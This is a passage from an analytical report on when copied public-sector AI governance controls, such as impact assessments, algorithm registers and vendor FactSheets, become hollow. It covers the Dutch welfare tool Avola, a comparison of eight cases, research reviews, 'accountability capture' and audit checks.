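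Comparison would help buyers if they could use the answers to rank products and sometimes chose a different one as a result. So far, buyers cannot rank products from the FactSheets because vendors have reported so few comparable results. Vendors would need to run the same test as well as answer the same questions.

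## When does a copied control become hollow?

A control is hollow if its answers could not have changed any decision. Copying a template can save a small city weeks of drafting, but it can also separate the form from the reviewers, contract rights and deadlines that made people act on the answers. Copying alone does not make a control hollow. Six conditions seem to make that outcome more likely, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

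### People, readers and exemptions

A copied form often loses its effect when a public body adopts it without the people and meetings that supported it. The State Department and Homeland Security had the same privacy duty, but only Homeland Security had an experienced privacy office, and its assessments were far more thorough. Dutch teams worked with a facilitator and found new issues, but the trials had no comparison group to show how much the facilitator contributed.

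The risk also grows when nobody outside the project reads the answers. A project team can still act on what it finds, but it has a deadline to meet and usually wants the system to go ahead. An outside reader helps only if that person has some authority. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These staff had often made their documents and tools a standard part of product releases, but the products frequently stayed the same, partly because ethics staff had no authority over them. They did better when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product defect. American city employees described something similar when their reviewers could object to a purchase but not block it. In the hypothetical benefits agency, a reviewer without a veto might be listened to when warning that a score could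 lose the agency a discrimination case, but not when raising a harm that was probably lawful.

Agencies often decide for themselves whether a control applies. In one year, US agencies moved 44 of 272 systems out of the category with the strictest duties, many without a stated reason. An exempt system has no assessment that could be hollow, but the exemption itself can be hollow if nobody could have rejected it. This discretion is not always harmful. For example, Homeland Security assessed its border system when it could have skipped the work, and the organisations in the Dutch trials volunteered. The danger is that an agency with something to hide can use the same discretion to avoid an assessment.

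Officials also have little reason to investigate if they can leave an answer blank or use a stock one without consequences. The US Justice Department used one sentence to justify 32 classifications, and 21 of 39 vendor FactSheets included no performance results. A deadline led the US Department of Veterans Affairs to supply many of the answers it had left out, but it is harder to show that the answers changed a decision.

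### Missing facts and late assessments

Sometimes only the supplier has the information a control requires. The Dutch passport office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged photographs correctly. Suppliers can lack information too, and many American vendors do not know what data went into the models they build on. Officials can partly address this by testing the system's results on a random sample of cases, which does not require the source code. They would still need the supplier's help to find out why errors occur and correct them.

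Timing is the condition closest to the definition of a hollow control. If the agency has signed a contract it cannot leave, no answer on the assessment form can change the purchase. But the agency might still be able to raise the threshold for stopping payments from 80 to 90, rewrite its letters or publish the error rate. A late assessment is hollow only if the agency can no longer make these changes either. The State Department's late changes to its passports suggest that designs can be changed for longer than project managers admit.

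The other five conditions make an answer less likely to matter, but it can still matter under any of them. A conscientious official can investigate a blank field even when leaving it blank carries no penalty, and a supplier can volunteer bad news.

### One system under two controls

The Dutch welfare tool Avola is a rare case in which outsiders could examine both a register entry and the rights assessment behind it. The municipality, which De Troya and colleagues do not name, classed the tool as high risk.

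The rights assessment contained no evidence of a violation, but it included little information that would have revealed one. Officials gave no figure for errors because they did not track them. They wrote that the tool went through "legal tests" before deployment, but did not describe the tests. The assessment is supposed to involve a range of people, including citizens and civil society groups, but the municipality lacked the capacity to organise this. An interview with one of its staff suggested that the answers were thin because of a shortage of expertise or resources, not a wish to conceal anything.

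The company that built Avola may have evaluated it thoroughly. The municipality sends the company incident reports, but a civil society adviser could not tell whether these covered wrong advice about individual applicants or only technical faults. A claimant's lawyer who wanted the error rate might therefore have to ask the company, which could refuse.

De Troya and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety, to work out what harm these gaps could allow. The analyst starts with a loss to prevent, such as the wrongful denial of a benefit, and looks for missing actions or feedback that could lead to it. In one of their scenarios, a government database holds outdated information about an applicant. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts, and the caseworker accepts its advice because the tool seems only to carry out the rules. The applicant's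 complaint goes back to the same caseworker. Even if the caseworker corrects the decision, the underlying fault may remain because nobody adds up such complaints and asks the company to fix it.

The study does not report that any of these possible failures happened. Still, they show why calling errors "marginal", as the officials did, is a poor substitute for giving a number. Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications a year and the tool gives wrong advice on 0.5 percent of them, affecting 50 households. If 40 of the errors came from the same outdated database, staff could find the fault by counting errors by cause, but might miss it if they handled 50 complaints separately.

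It is harder to say whether the assessment was hollow. The city's aldermen rely on risk assessments when they approve or reject a system before use, so they could have refused Avola or asked for better tests. But on this evidence, they had no error rate to consider. The register entry did not date the assessment, so outsiders could not tell whether it came before the purchase. De Troya and colleagues report no change to the tool, the assessment or the entry resulting from either control. Because Avola applies written rules, the city had an inexpensive way to check it. Legal experts could decide a few hundred past applications again without seeing Avola's advice, and the city could compare the results.

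### The cases compared

The table compares eight cases with the six conditions. "Yes" means the condition was present, which is a bad sign. "Unknown" means the published evidence does not show whether it was present.

| Case | People and meetings missing | Agency could opt out | Weak answers cost nothing | No outside reader with power | Supplier held key facts | Came after the decision | Known effect |
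|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State Department passports** | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | No | Unknown | None from the assessment |
| **Homeland Security border forms** | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Disputed | Influenced the design and perhaps the cancellation |
| **Canada's assessments** | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Varies | Varies | Lawyers learned from one; design changes unknown |
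| **Uruguay's questionnaire** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No documented use |
| **Dutch guided trials** | No | Yes | Partly | Varies | Varies | Varies | Teams planned actions; results unknown |
| **Avola's rights assessment** | Partly | Unknown | Yes | No | Possibly | Unknown | None reported |
| **Vendor FactSheets** | Varies | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes | Varies | Unknown |
| **Justice Department exemptions** | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

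The comparison cannot isolate one cause, because Homeland Security, the only case with a documented influence on a system's design, had several advantages at once. The final column also mostly reflects a lack of follow-up research, so several of these controls could have changed systems without anyone outside knowing. The table is more useful for ruling out simple explanations. For example, the freedom to opt out is not enough by itself to make a control hollow, because Homeland Security had it too.

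### Why similar measures have different results

Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, reviewed 21 studies of how public bodies put AI principles into practice. They used realist review, a method for studying why a measure works in one setting and fails in another, rather than calculating its average effect. For each measure, they recorded the setting, how staff responded and the result. For example, an audit might lead one office to look for problems early and another to produce paperwork for the auditor.

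Audits tended to support accountability and fairness where regulation was strong and the organisation had the capacity to follow up. In a fragmented organisation, an audit made the agency look more open without making anyone answerable. Impact assessments somewhat improved transparency and privacy during design, but these gains faded once the systems were in use because the organisations cared more about documentation than action. The ethics board for AuroraAI, a Finnish public service programme, brought different specialists together and supported the use of anonymised data, but its influence was limited because officials set it up late.

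Gagua and colleagues attribute the differences to three dynamics. The first is whether a control becomes part of ordinary roles and routines. The second is the balance between technical staff and people who know the service. Developers sometimes defined what an audit or assessment would cover, which left out the knowledge of other staff. In the benefits agency, a data scientist could choose overall accuracy as the only metric, and an investigator who remembered the focus on single parents might never see that choice. The third is trust and transparency. Explanations of a system's output sometimes made staff rely on it more, because they could see a reason but had not learned how to question it. This is a problem for governments that treat more information as a safeguard in itself.

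The review also covers Canada's directive. It credits the directive with greater transparency but links it to biased testing, which it attributes to weak enforcement and departments' failure to make the rules part of their work. That assessment rests on a study published in 2020, the year departments first had to comply, so it is weak evidence of how the directive works now.

Gagua and colleagues offer plausible explanations but do not claim to have proved causes. The original studies seldom stated why a measure had its effect, so the reviewers often had to infer it. Unmeasured differences between organisations could also explain some of the results. The reviewers recorded 28 unintended failures of accountability and 14 intended improvements, but these are counts of findings in a small group of studies, nine of them Scandinavian, and not a failure rate.

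There is even less research on particular controls. Peters, in *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, reviewed 24 articles and found only two that discussed impact assessments and two that discussed audits. Eight of the articles named no concrete governance mechanism. Like the other review, Peters concludes that many current practices are symbolic. But both reviews use institutional theory to interpret their material, and that theory leads researchers to look for symbolic compliance.

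### When records change the work

Record-keeping can create a different problem, because people may change their behaviour to suit the record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 1993 article by Philip Agre about computers in the workplace. Agre argued that a computer can track an activity only after someone has divided it into units that the computer can record. Managers then reorganise the work around those units, and staff adjust to what the system counts. Chappidi and colleagues call this process "accountability capture" when the records are meant to support oversight.

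Their example is office attendance. A company that records when employees badge in may find that some have a coffee and leave, so it starts to record how long they stay. Each change makes the record more detailed, but a longer stay is still not the same as more work.

The same thing could happen in the benefits agency. To show that people remain in charge, the agency logs every case where an investigator overrules the fraud score, along with a written reason. Managers then use the log to compare investigators, and those who often disagree with the score look slow. Investigators start accepting scores they would once have overruled, and the share of overruled scores drops from 12 to 3 percent. An auditor might conclude that the score had become more accurate, when the log had actually weakened the human check it was supposed to document.

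Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, in 21 countries and many industries. Fifty-eight reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. For example, some staff had become more careful or took documentation more seriously. But 23 respondents had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping, and 47 said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets and reversing them after the audits.

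The survey was not specifically about public bodies. It recruited people through an online platform, most with no more than five years' experience, and relied on what they reported. It is good evidence that these effects occur, but not of how common they are in government. The positive answers are consistent with the Dutch finding that registering a system made some civil servants think about whether they could justify it. The benefits agency could keep that advantage and reduce the risk by barring managers from using the log to rate individual investigators.

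### Controls that fill up later

A defender of empty forms could reply that they are an early stage, and that a rule staff ignore this year may give someone the authority to insist on it later. Gagua and colleagues lend this some support, arguing that the gap between policy and practice tends to be widest while a practice is new, and that AI governance is still at that stage.

Organisation theorists have documented the change in other fields. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting method while its officials went on allocating money in their old way. To keep up the appearance of using the method, the officials recruited people who understood it. The recruits believed in the method, and as they gained influence, the agency began using it to make its actual allocations.

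Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American elementary school that had long accepted accountability in principle while teachers ran their classrooms largely as they liked. When a new principal began to enforce it, teachers and administrators had to tie their everyday work to the policy, a process that Carrigan (2020), in *Inhabited institutionalism*, calls "recoupling". The change upset the teachers' routines and led to turmoil. Cleckner and Hallett, in *Inhabited Institutionalism*, an entry on Encyclopedia.pub, warn that closer enforcement can threaten an institution's legitimacy if its members consider the imposed practices ineffective or insincere.

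Each organisation changed because someone arrived who took the rule seriously and had, or gained, the power to apply it, not merely because time had passed. These are only two cases, and researchers could study them because the change had happened, so they do not show how many ceremonial rules stay ceremonial. Controls can also lose their effect, as Homeland Security's privacy assessments seem to have done after the first privacy officer left.

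The objection is therefore a good reason to keep a weak control if an agency is hiring people to run it and giving them access to decision-makers, but not to leave the control unchanged. Claimants are harmed while they wait for it to work, and once staff begin to follow a form, its questions may turn out to be the wrong ones. If the benefits agency started to enforce an assessment that never mentioned single parents, its staff would have more work and the score would still be just as biased.

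### Checks an auditor could run

An auditor with access to internal files can test whether a copied control is hollow much better than a reader of the public documents can. It is easy to start with repeated text. The auditor would remove standard facts, such as the name of the accountable official, and quotations from the law, then group the answers that are still identical. Ten chatbots from one supplier may reasonably share a paragraph on risk, but if a fraud score has the same paragraph, the auditor should ask for the notes behind both answers. Identical conclusions are acceptable if the notes show that the systems were assessed separately.

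Auditors should count blank answers by question, because an overall average can hide gaps in an important one. Suppose an agency has 100 assessments with 20 questions each, and 5 percent of the 2,000 answers are blank. If all 100 blanks are for the question on error rates, the agency has not reported an error rate for any system. Auditors should count "not applicable" and "confirmed by supplier" separately, since staff who learn that blanks attract attention can easily enter one of these instead.

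The most direct check is to count the systems that officials changed, delayed or refused because of an answer in the assessment. This requires internal files, including a list of abandoned projects. A small office may have no changes to show even if its control works. If a useful assessment would change one system in ten, an office that assessed five systems would still have a 59 percent chance of changing none. With 40 systems, the chance falls to about 1.5 percent, so a record with no changes would need explaining. The auditor should also look at what changed, because an agency could raise its count with trivial edits such as spelling corrections. One survey respondent said colleagues had altered records for audits and then changed them back, so version histories are safer evidence than current files.

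Finally, the auditor can compare the date of each assessment with the dates the agency signed the contract and launched the system. If the benefits agency signed in November, completed its assessment on 1 March and launched on 8 March, it had a week to act on anything it found, which is too short to retest a fraud score. The March document might be an update, so the auditor should look for an earlier version. A very long gap between assessment and launch is also suspicious, because the supplier may have changed the software in the meantime. If the assessment came after the contract, the auditor should read the termination clause and ask who could have used it.
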